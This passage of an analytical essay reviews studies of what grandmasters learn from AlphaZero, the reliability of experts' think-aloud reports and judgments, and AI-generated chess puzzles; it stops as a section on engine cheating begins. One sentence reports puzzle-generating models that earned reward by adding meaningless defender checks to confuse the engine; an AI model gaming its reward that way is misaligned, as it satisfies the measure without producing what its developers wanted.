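Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, which differed from person to person. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines added. In the third, they tried new puzzles, usually four per concept, which Schut and colleagues had randomly assigned to that phase. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts in every phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

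| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Different puzzles seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 24 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 24 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 24 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 31 |

The earlier preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, says that the grandmasters saw 36, 36, 36 and 48 puzzles, apparently counting the first set again when they were shown it with solutions. It also gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, when it should now be 9.

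All four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's ideas for as long as the experiment allowed. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards, so they still missed more than half. Their comments suggest a more complete success. They called the ideas "clever", "very interesting" and "something new", and one described an idea as "very nice" but hard to spot.

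If each grandmaster did better on the concepts they had praised, praise would be some evidence of learning. Outsiders can't check this because Schut and colleagues withhold the individual answers for privacy reasons.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, White is about to make its ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings out a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with the pawn move h6, and then retreats to e3. Both lines leave the bishop on e3 with Black to move. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7 in AlphaZero's line.

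A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, having also won a pawn on the way. By the usual count, White has given 9 points for 7. White would be lost if Black's h-pawn were still on h7, but on h6 it leaves Black's king exposed, and Schut and colleagues say that White is better.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but they think using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice may be new. A good test of understanding would have been to show the grandmaster the position just before the sacrifice twice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7. A grandmaster who understood the idea would give up the queen only with the pawn on h6, while one who had merely learned that AlphaZero tends to play sacrifices would do it both times.

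In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one line, White later offers a pawn with b4, next to its own king. The grandmaster called Qd2 "useful" and said that preparing b4 was "not natural". Schut and colleagues apply both phrases to the concept as a whole, which makes the comment sound more like a judgment of one shared idea than it was.

The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2, though it is hard to say what they learned. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats for long-term purposes and often improves the placement of the pieces, but that would describe a lot of good chess. They admit that the common element in the two puzzles is perhaps not immediately clear. A person can learn a pattern without being able to describe it, and chess teachers rely on this when they set puzzles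 by theme. But if nobody can state the idea, we need more than two correct answers to be confident that the grandmaster learned it.

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also gives an example of a concept the grandmasters did not grasp, with puzzles in which AlphaZero's moves were g4 and 18.a4. Elsewhere in the preprint, a grandmaster rejects a g4 that leads to a draw as "practically definitely a wrong move". The remark could mean that the move is almost certainly wrong, or that it is wrong in practice, against a human opponent. If the grandmaster meant that it is wrong in practice, he or she may not disagree with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while a grandmaster often does well to choose a move that sets a fallible opponent more problems.

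### Naming the move and choosing another

Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that the grandmasters often named AlphaZero's move while explaining their thoughts but then chose a different one, which the researchers call overthinking.

So in many of these failures, the grandmaster had thought of the right move but didn't trust it. This is a problem for anyone who uses comments to measure understanding. A researcher who read "Bg5 is interesting here, to provoke h6" might reasonably record that the grandmaster had grasped the idea, even though the grandmaster ended up preferring Be3. Attachment to familiar ideas may partly explain such choices. Leela's network similarly switched from the winning move to a quieter one in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied.

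I would be cautious about raising the scores to give grandmasters some credit for naming AlphaZero's move without playing it, because strong players name several candidates in a difficult position. If there are eight sensible moves and a player mentions four of them, AlphaZero's choice will be among them half the time by luck. The important question is how the grandmasters changed after the lesson. If they named AlphaZero's move more often, the lesson had brought new moves to mind. If they became more likely to play the move once they had named it, the lesson had changed how they judged it.

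### Did the lessons cause the improvement?

The improvement is probably not pure chance, but the statistical evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They tested 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a reported standard error of 0.12. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts), but the standard error seems too small. Given these results, the standard error would be smallest if five scores rose by two puzzles, three rose by one and two fell by one, and it would still be about 0.32. The 95% range for the average gain would then be at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. If we count only rises and falls, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

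Chance differences in puzzle difficulty add to the uncertainty. Random assignment means the later puzzles were not systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per set, one easy position can change a score by 25 points. These differences could not average out across grandmasters because each had different concepts. A simple remedy would have been to give two grandmasters the same concepts and swap the two sets of puzzles between them.

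The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Even if the gain is real, practice could explain some of it. The grandmasters may also have learned what kind of move was usually the answer. In one of the published examples, most players would continue an attack with Rxh5, but AlphaZero plays Qc1 and regroups on the other side of the board. After seeing a dozen solutions like this, a grandmaster might start to distrust the obvious move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues recognize this possibility and reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas. That is true, but these players had solved only a quarter of the puzzles at the start, so a hint of this kind could still have helped them a lot.

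Schut and colleagues had already used a suitable control in their experiment with the student network, where they compared concept training with training on random AlphaZero positions. They could have done the same with people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test. It would also have helped to make the natural move the correct answer in, say, a third of the final puzzles, because anyone who had simply learned to play strange moves would have lost points on them.

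The marking is another problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues say they did not remove puzzles in which other moves were nearly as good, and in one puzzle many moves were viable. A grandmaster could therefore lose a point for a good move, or gain one by learning to predict AlphaZero's choices without playing any better. A strong independent engine could have measured how much worse each answer was than the best move. The researchers also marked a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. This reduces the concern about lucky guesses, but makes the score depend partly on someone's interpretation of a verbal report.

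### Why use is better evidence than approval

Despite these faults, the experiment could have shown, as an interview could not, that the grandmasters praised AlphaZero's ideas but solved no more puzzles than before. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that approval is much easier to obtain than improvement. They taught the basic chess tactics of forks and pins to people they recruited online. When a learner made a mistake in practice, the program recommended a move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help and rated the program. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality, so satisfaction is poor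 evidence that an explanation is good. Their learners were far from grandmasters, but the AlphaZero study needed a similar control group that received empty explanations.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, score a description of an engine's strategy by how well someone plays after reading it. Most of their players were language models, which they tested on 100 puzzles with and without help. Naming the relevant concepts, such as a fork or king safety, usually made little difference. Descriptions based on the engine's lines helped more, though usually less than the lines themselves. This supports Schut and colleagues' decision to show the grandmasters moves instead of explanations. It also suggests that a commentator could name the right concept and still leave the listener unable to use it.

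At each turn, Cui and colleagues also try several replies by the opponent, not just the expected one, and continue with the one the player handles worst. A similar test of the 9.Bg5 idea could have Black ignore the bishop and see what the grandmaster does, because a grandmaster who can follow the plan only when Black cooperates doesn't fully understand it.

None of these tests shows why AlphaZero chose its moves. The positions that share v may also share a pawn structure or an opening, and a grandmaster could have learned to predict the moves from that instead. Even the student network learned from AlphaZero's move probabilities on selected positions and never received v itself. To show that AlphaZero uses the concept, researchers would have to change the activity along v and see whether the program stops playing moves like Bg5.

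### Learning from machines since then

Nobody appears to have published a controlled replication of the grandmaster experiment. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies the related question of whether concepts inside a chess network survive in unfamiliar positions. It uses Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and finds that probes for human concepts become less accurate there. Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. A Chess960 puzzle might be a good way to test whether a grandmaster has learned a general idea or a pattern tied to familiar positions.

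Broader evidence from Go suggests that professionals can learn something from machines. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They used the Go engine KataGo to predict who would control each point, repeatedly added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. This interdependence increased in professional games from 1980 to 2026, peaking in 2016–2019, just after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top professional. Modern professionals come close to a strong engine on this measure.

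However, the increase began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs were improving at that time, but a historical trend cannot separate their influence from that of other changes in the professional game. It also doesn't show whether players understand the new style or have memorized sequences that lead to it. Players' error rates still rise as fights accumulate.

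### When experts judge AI-made puzzles

Google DeepMind has also asked chess experts to judge AI-generated puzzles. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network on puzzles from Lichess, then rewarded it for positions with a single winning move that a deep engine search finds and a shallow one misses. Eight strong players, with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400, rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). The puzzles were shown in shuffled order.

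| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| AI, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| AI, selected by people for a booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

This design is better than only asking experts for their opinion of AI puzzles, because their ratings can be compared with those they gave human puzzles. Raters found the AI puzzles more creative than the book puzzles only when experienced players had hand-picked them, and then by 0.09 points, much less than the spread of the ratings. They rated the automatically selected puzzles less creative than those from books, more creative than those from Lichess, and the least realistic of all. Feng and colleagues warn that a high reward does not guarantee a puzzle that people find creative. Some of their models,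 for example, learned to confuse the engine by letting the defender give meaningless checks.

*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that three well-known chess writers then reviewed the booklet: Matthew Sadler, the grandmaster Jonathan Levitt, and Amatzia Avni, an International Master of chess composition. Their feedback was generally positive but included complaints that some positions were trivial or unrealistic, and they rarely chose the same favourites. All three admired one puzzle in which White leaves both rooks to be captured and then makes a long, quiet queen retreat to the corner.

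Experts' approval is a reasonable measure of a puzzle's beauty, because beauty depends on what people think. It is much weaker evidence of what the generator has learned. The network produces only the starting position, one character at a time, and chess engines check the solution. The generator never had to find the line containing the queen retreat that impressed the experts.

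## When can an expert's spoken account of thinking be trusted?

The grandmasters who solved AlphaZero's puzzles wrote down their own thoughts, whereas Kramnik explained a program's play. Psychologists have mostly studied people describing their own thinking, which ought to be the easier task. They have found that people report some parts of their thinking well and others badly, and that accuracy depends largely on whether the researcher asks what they are thinking or why they did something.

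### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon proposed what is still the leading theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later developed it in their book *Protocol Analysis*. They argue that people can report only what they are attending to, or what they attended to earlier and still remember. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally will have a carried 3 and the intermediate result 315 in mind, and can say each aloud as it comes up. But someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report.

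The theory has three levels of verbalisation, which the chess examples below illustrate.

| Level | What the speaker does | Chess example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words or numbers | "Knight takes, pawn takes" | None |
| 2 | Puts a picture or other wordless thought into words | Describing an imagined position after an exchange | Slower, but otherwise the same |
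| 3 | Selects, infers or explains something they would not normally attend to | Giving a reason for every move | The thinking itself may change |

In a think-aloud study, people voice their thoughts during a task without explaining them, which should keep what they say at levels 1 and 2. This takes some practice, because people are used to explaining their thoughts to a listener. Ericsson and Simon recommend warming up on a multiplication problem such as 24 × 36, which should produce fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see" (*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, 1998). By that standard, a chess player who speaks in fluent, well-ordered paragraphs is probably explaining.

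Asking people for reasons changes the task because they have to find them. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith (1962), which Ericsson and Simon review, some people had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and later did much better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found the same improvement when people stated their reasons only to themselves, so apparently searching for reasons helped and saying them aloud made no difference.

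Explaining can also change how experienced people make judgments. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists judged a series of profiles twice. Those who had to explain their judgments the second time took two or three times as long, and seem to have weighted the facts in the profiles differently than before. Ericsson and Simon interpret this to mean that the psychologists normally recognised a type of case at a glance, and that having to explain made them reason it out. The same could happen to a grandmaster who recognises a good move at a glance.

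### How much does speaking change performance?

The largest test of the theory is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), which combined the results of many experiments to compare people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) reports that participants thought aloud in 47 of the studies (1,995 participants) and were asked for explanations in 27 (875 participants).

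The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, although people took longer when thinking aloud. If we treat the 47 studies as one big experiment, the 95% range is roughly −0.07 to 0.01, so the average effect on performance must be tiny.

Asking for explanations had a clear effect, but its size is less certain. Hertzum and Holmegaard put it at 24% of the variation in performance. With groups of equal size, this would mean a difference of more than one standard deviation between people who explained and people who worked silently, which would be remarkably large for a change of instructions. The original figure may have been a correlation of 0.24, which would account for only about 6% of the variation (0.24² ≈ 0.06), or a difference of about half a standard deviation.

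Explaining usually improved performance, but there are exceptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard mention a study by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei (2000) in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who said nothing.

An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four tasks: mentally adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing between two gambles and completing visual patterns. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the sums by 14 percentage points and raised it on the gambles by 20, an average gain of only 3 points across those two tasks.

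Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could interfere when people must keep partial results in mind, so the drop on the sums is not much of a problem for them. The gambles are harder for them to explain. Students had to choose the bet with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. People can easily put this arithmetic into words, so thinking aloud should not have changed their accuracy. Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have worked harder because someone was listening. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on the visual patterns, although these looked risky because students had to translate them into words.

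Only six students did each task under each condition, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the experiment gives researchers good reason to follow Russo and colleagues' recommendation to include a silent group instead of relying on the theory to predict which tasks are safe.

Chess could well be one of the less safe tasks for thinking aloud, since players spend much of their time imagining positions. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), who found that speaking made people worse at spatial puzzles but not at verbal ones. If the same is true of chess, a grandmaster who thinks aloud may report their thoughts faithfully and still play worse than usual.

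Asking players to report their thoughts after they finish avoids some of this interference but creates other problems, including forgetting. Russo and colleagues also asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after each problem. When students had only their answer in front of them, they made an average of 4.6 statements about a visual pattern, while students who thought aloud made 17.7. The students relying on recall had apparently forgotten most of what they had been thinking.

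Students who recalled their thinking while looking at a sum again made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 for students who thought aloud as they worked. The students who thought aloud may have left out some steps, but it is also likely that those who saw the sum again worked out some steps afresh and mistook them for memories. A chess player who annotates a finished game also has the board in view, and can easily find a good reason for a move played on instinct.

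### Do people know why they chose something?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the best-known attack on verbal reports, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give reasons for their behaviour are often making a plausible guess. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

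*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision with the process of making it. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and thought the last pair was the sheerest, without knowing why it seemed so. But her answer would still mislead a researcher who wants to know what determined her choice.

Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment that is more relevant to commentators, because it compares people's explanations of their own judgments with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and said how each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how each fact would influence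 someone.

| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but outsiders guessed those influences just as accurately, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, both groups were badly wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people. They propose that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

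That is a good standard, but these results are weaker than they look. Each correlation uses only five facts, so the 95% range for the −0.31 correlation is about −0.94 to 0.79. The correlations also use averages over many readers, which would hide the self-knowledge of a woman who correctly said she cared about spilled coffee far more than most people do. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong.

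People can explain choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred that face.

Looking for reasons can also make a choice worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to rate several strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated the jams. Hertzum and Holmegaard explain such results as a shift from looking for the best option to looking for the one with the best reasons. A chess player who has to justify every move could similarly reject a strong one because it is hard to defend in words.

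### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's results but say the questions were bad. In one study, the experimenter told people they had taken more electric shock than average and asked them why. They couldn't answer from memory, because they had never compared themselves with the average. Other studies asked people how they would have reacted if something had been different, or questioned them so late that they had forgotten the relevant thoughts. In Ericsson and Simon's view, people asked such questions have to invent a theory about themselves, so it is no surprise that the theory is often wrong.

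The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Maier (1931). He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third reported that his hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that those who didn't mention the hint said the solution came in a single step, while everyone who remembered more than one step did mention it. But Nisbett and Wilson had already noted in 1977 that when Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, they said the useless one had helped and the real one hadn't. So even the people who correctly credited the swinging cord may have been guessing.

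The reply works against much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, and equally against the choice blindness and jam studies, where people also had to give reasons. Ericsson (2002) makes a similar distinction for verbal overshadowing, in which describing something such as a face makes people worse at recognising it later. He contrasts the procedures that cause this effect with ones that let people express their thoughts freely. But the reply does not explain the results for gambles in Russo and colleagues' experiment, where the students were told only to think aloud.

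Ericsson and Simon's defense of verbal reports gives little support for relying on chess commentary, because it excludes requests for explanations and commentators mostly provide explanations.

### What experts leave out

Practice makes some accounts of thinking less complete. As a skill becomes automatic, people stop noticing the intermediate steps, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert can't. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts describing a complex task omit about 70% of the decisions they make. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* reports that expert clinical teachers recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions.

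To measure such omissions, researchers need a fuller account to compare with the expert's own. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared films of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, with detailed interviews they gave afterwards about the same operation, to see how much knowledge the interviews added. This method may underestimate the omissions, because some steps may be so automatic that no interview can recover them. It may also overestimate them if detailed questions lead the experts to invent decisions they don't make, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

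A chess player thinking aloud would probably leave out less than these percentages suggest. The surgeons were describing a procedure in general, whereas a player with a position to solve is voicing thoughts as they occur. Ericsson and Simon say that experts in many fields still put their planning and evaluation into words when they think aloud. Experts are most likely to leave out whatever made them consider a move in the first place. Ericsson and Simon cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who observed that grandmasters often don't voice information that leads them straight to a move.

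A grandmaster may give a fairly full account of the moves they calculated but say almost nothing about why only those moves came to mind. If a thought is missing from that account, that is weak evidence that the grandmaster did not have it.

### From the player to the commentator

De Groot's experiments, published in 1946, are still a good model for studying chess thinking. He gave strong players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to choose the best move while thinking aloud. Later research found that success at this task is closely related to tournament strength, so the task seems to capture the skill players use in real games. Suppose a player says "if I take the knight, I lose my queen" and then leaves the knight alone. The remark came before the choice and fits it, so it is good evidence that the danger to the queen was one of the player's reasons. Caution is still needed,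 because a player can mention a move favourably without playing it, as some grandmasters did in the AlphaZero puzzles.

A commentator on AlphaZero's games explains moves that the program has already chosen. A complete and accurate record of the commentator's thoughts would show which features of the position they noticed, which lines they calculated and how they arrived at an explanation, but none of this happened inside AlphaZero. The record is evidence about the commentator's model of chess, and it is evidence about AlphaZero only if that model has something in common with AlphaZero's.

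Honesty and good self-knowledge are therefore less useful than they seem, because a commentator can understand their own thinking perfectly and still be completely wrong about the program. A commentator can also be right about the program without knowing how they reached their opinion, if their beliefs about chess happen to fit it.

Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, at least roughly, how much weight they give to different facts. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that they are remembering the rules they were taught rather than drawing on self-knowledge. If so, one stockbroker's description of how another weighs the facts might predict the first stockbroker's own judgments just as well as a self-description would, because both learned the same rules. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so a grandmaster can't assume that it learned the rules taught to chess players.

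We can put the point more exactly with Bayes' rule. Let R be the claim that a certain feature, such as the black king's weakness, influenced the program's choice, and let C be the event that the commentator mentions that feature. Then

odds of R after the comment = odds of R before × P(C | R) / P(C | not R)

The last fraction compares how often the commentator mentions the feature when it matters to the program with how often they mention it when it doesn't. Suppose we start with even odds, and the commentator mentions king safety in 80% of the positions where it matters to the program. If they also mention it in 70% of the positions where it doesn't, the comment raises the probability of R only from 50% to 53%. If they mention it in 20% of those positions, the probability rises to 80%.

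These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for grandmasters and AlphaZero. But many attacking moves expose the enemy king, so a commentator could mention king safety after nearly all of them without knowing anything about the program. To test whether comments reflect more than general chess knowledge, researchers could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. One grandmaster would study many of the program's games, and another would see none. Both would then predict which features would influence the program in new positions, and researchers would check the predictions by changing those features. If the grandmaster who had studied the games did no better than the other, that grandmaster's explanations probably came from general chess knowledge.

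### When human reasons may fit a machine

The best argument for trusting a commentator is that the game limits the ways of playing well. Ericsson and Simon found that people of the same skill level think about a task in similar ways, which they attribute to the structure of the task. A chess program plays by the same rules as a person, and it would lose if it regularly overlooked attacks on its queen, so it must have some way of dealing with them. McGrath and colleagues provide some support for this argument, since they used probes to find information about many familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero.

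This argument is strongest for simple, important facts and weakens as the explanation gets more specific. We can be fairly sure that a strong chess program avoids losing its queen for nothing. But it may not think in terms of "weak squares" or plan to attack on one side of the board, because there may be many other ways to find the same moves. People who think alike about a task also share the same kind of brain and often the same teachers, so their agreement doesn't show that the task alone led them to think that way.

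An expert's account of a move is easiest to trust when the move forces a win. Suppose AlphaZero sacrifices a rook, every other move loses, and a commentator says, "It gives up the rook because the king has no escape from the back rank." The commentator has probably identified what makes the move good. We can then move one black pawn so that the king can escape and the sacrifice fails. If the program stops sacrificing the rook, the escape square matters to its choice, as the commentator implied. If the network still prefers the sacrifice when run without search, it may be responding to a familiar pattern, and the search may be checking whether the king can escape.

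A commentator's reasoning is also more useful if it leads to the program's move before the commentator has seen it. Researchers could follow de Groot and ask a grandmaster to think aloud while solving a position, and only then reveal what AlphaZero played. If the moves match, we at least know that the grandmaster's reasons are enough to produce the move. If they don't, any explanation the grandmaster gives for AlphaZero's move is a theory made up afterwards. So commentary is likely to be least reliable for the surprising moves that people most want explained.

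Even a match is limited evidence, because a good move can have several good reasons. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence. If a grandmaster and a network misjudge the same unusual positions, and both judge them correctly after the same small change to the board, they are more likely to be responding to the same thing. How often this happens would depend on how the network learned. A network trained to predict human moves has to reproduce human mistakes to predict them accurately, while AlphaZero learned without human games.

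The sequences of moves a commentator calculates are the easiest part of their account to compare with AlphaZero, because the program's search also consists of move sequences. If a grandmaster says that AlphaZero rejected a capture because of a particular reply, researchers can check a record of the search to see whether the program examined that reply and how its evaluation of the capture changed. A remark that the program "wanted more space" has no such counterpart in the search. To test it, researchers would have to look inside the network or predict how the program will play in positions where gaining space is a bad idea.

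## How accurately do strong players judge positions and recognise machine play?

Commentators on AlphaZero also say which side stands better, and sometimes that only a machine would have played a particular move. Researchers have tested players on both kinds of judgment. They can check the second kind with certainty because they know whether a human or a machine chose each move.

### Judging a position in five seconds

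In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues tested 63 players, including eight rated above 2700, a level only 39 people in the world had reached at the time. They showed players 56 positions from recent games between strong professionals, each for five seconds, and asked them to choose one of seven evaluations, ranging from a decisive advantage for White, through equality, to a decisive advantage for Black. The engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference answers, with eight positions for each evaluation. A player's error was the number of steps between their answer and Fritz's.

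| Group | Players | Average rating | Mean error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

These errors are large. Someone who always answered "equal" without looking at the board would have had a mean error of 12/7, or 1.71 steps. Candidate masters' mean error was only 8% lower, and world-class players' was 32% lower. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because an answer in the middle of the scale can never be more than three steps out. A player who sees that White has a small advantage but calls it decisive is two steps out, while someone who says "equal" is only one step out. So the mean error doesn't show how often players favoured the wrong side.

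Players judged crowded positions less accurately, with a mean error of 1.50 steps when there were about 25 pieces on the board and 1.31 when there were about 16. They also did worse when one side had a large advantage. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have little reason to study lost positions in depth, since players usually resign them. But the scale itself could produce some of the effect of a large advantage. A person who answers at random will be 1.7 steps out on average when the position is equal and 3 steps out when one side is winning, because larger errors are possible at the ends of the scale.

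Rating accounted for 44% of the variance in players' errors. This figure measures how closely errors tracked ratings, not how accurate the players were. In the fitted line, an extra 100 rating points is associated with an error only 0.07 of a step smaller. With 63 players, the 95% range for the 44% is about 25% to 61%, and the figure would probably be lower in a group with a narrower spread of ratings.

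Five seconds is too short for much calculation, so the experiment measures first impressions. A grandmaster who studies a position for ten minutes should do better. The results are still relevant to live commentary, where a grandmaster often has to react to a new position at once.

Fritz 12 is also much weaker than current engines, so some of the players' "errors" may be Fritz's. These mistakes would penalise the best players most, because they are the most likely to be right when they disagree with Fritz. But they can't explain most of the results. If Fritz had been off by one step in a quarter of the positions, a perfect judge would still have had a mean error of only 0.25. Chassy and colleagues published the positions, so anyone could rescore the answers with a modern engine if the players' individual responses were available.

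### What more time adds

Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes per position to find the best move while thinking aloud, then used an engine to compare the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that the final moves were better, especially in difficult positions. This was true of both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (average 1836).

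Overall, players chose the first move they had mentioned 45% of the time. The stronger players kept it 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% in difficult ones. According to Chassy and colleagues, the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. They object that players probably looked around the board before mentioning even the "first" move, which in similar studies took two or three minutes. If so, the gap between a first glance and a considered choice is larger than these figures suggest.

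Even the best players in the world choose worse moves when they have less time. Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of games that 20 grandmasters played in 1998 and 1999. In each pair, the same opponents played one game at about three minutes per move and another at about 7.5 seconds per move. They used a chess engine to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss was 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

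If a grandmaster says "that looks wrong" as soon as AlphaZero makes a difficult move, the remark is roughly equivalent to the first move a player mentions when considering a position. In difficult positions, strong players abandon most of their first suggestions once they have had time to think. Researchers who want to use such remarks as evidence should therefore ask the grandmaster again later.

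### Rating other people's moves

So far the players have judged positions or chosen moves for themselves. In Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988), a chess expert instead rated the quality of other players' moves, which is closer to what a commentator does. Three masters and three class B players (ordinary club players) played fast games and slower games of 40 moves in 90 minutes.

The expert rated the club players' moves lower in the fast games than in the slower ones, but did not rate the masters' moves lower, and Calderwood and colleagues concluded that masters rely mainly on intuition. However, Vidulich and Tsang point out that the ratings did not distinguish the two groups in the slower games. The masters were strong enough to beat the club players almost every time, so a valid measure of move quality should have distinguished them.

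This could have happened even if the expert judged each move sensibly. Suppose a master plays 40 moves that would each earn 4 out of 5, and a club player matches 38 of them but makes two terrible moves that earn 1. The club player's average is 3.85, only 0.15 below the master's. The two blunders would lose the game, yet ordinary inconsistency in the expert's ratings could easily hide so small a difference. This is more likely with only six players, and a study with so few players and one expert can't show that experts in general are so poor at the task.

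The engine measure used by Vidulich and Tsang distinguishes winners from losers. In slow games, losers gave away an average of 0.39 pawns per move and winners 0.15. An engine counts the full loss from a blunder that gives up a rook, whereas a rating from 1 to 5 limits how heavily a bad move can count. A researcher who asks a grandmaster to compare two versions of a program would do better to ask which moves lost the games than to average ratings of every move.

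### Spotting engine moves in human games

Chess players have good reason to learn to recognise machine play, because some opponents cheat with engines. According to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, and his student Jordan von Hippel ran two experiments on how well players detect such cheating.

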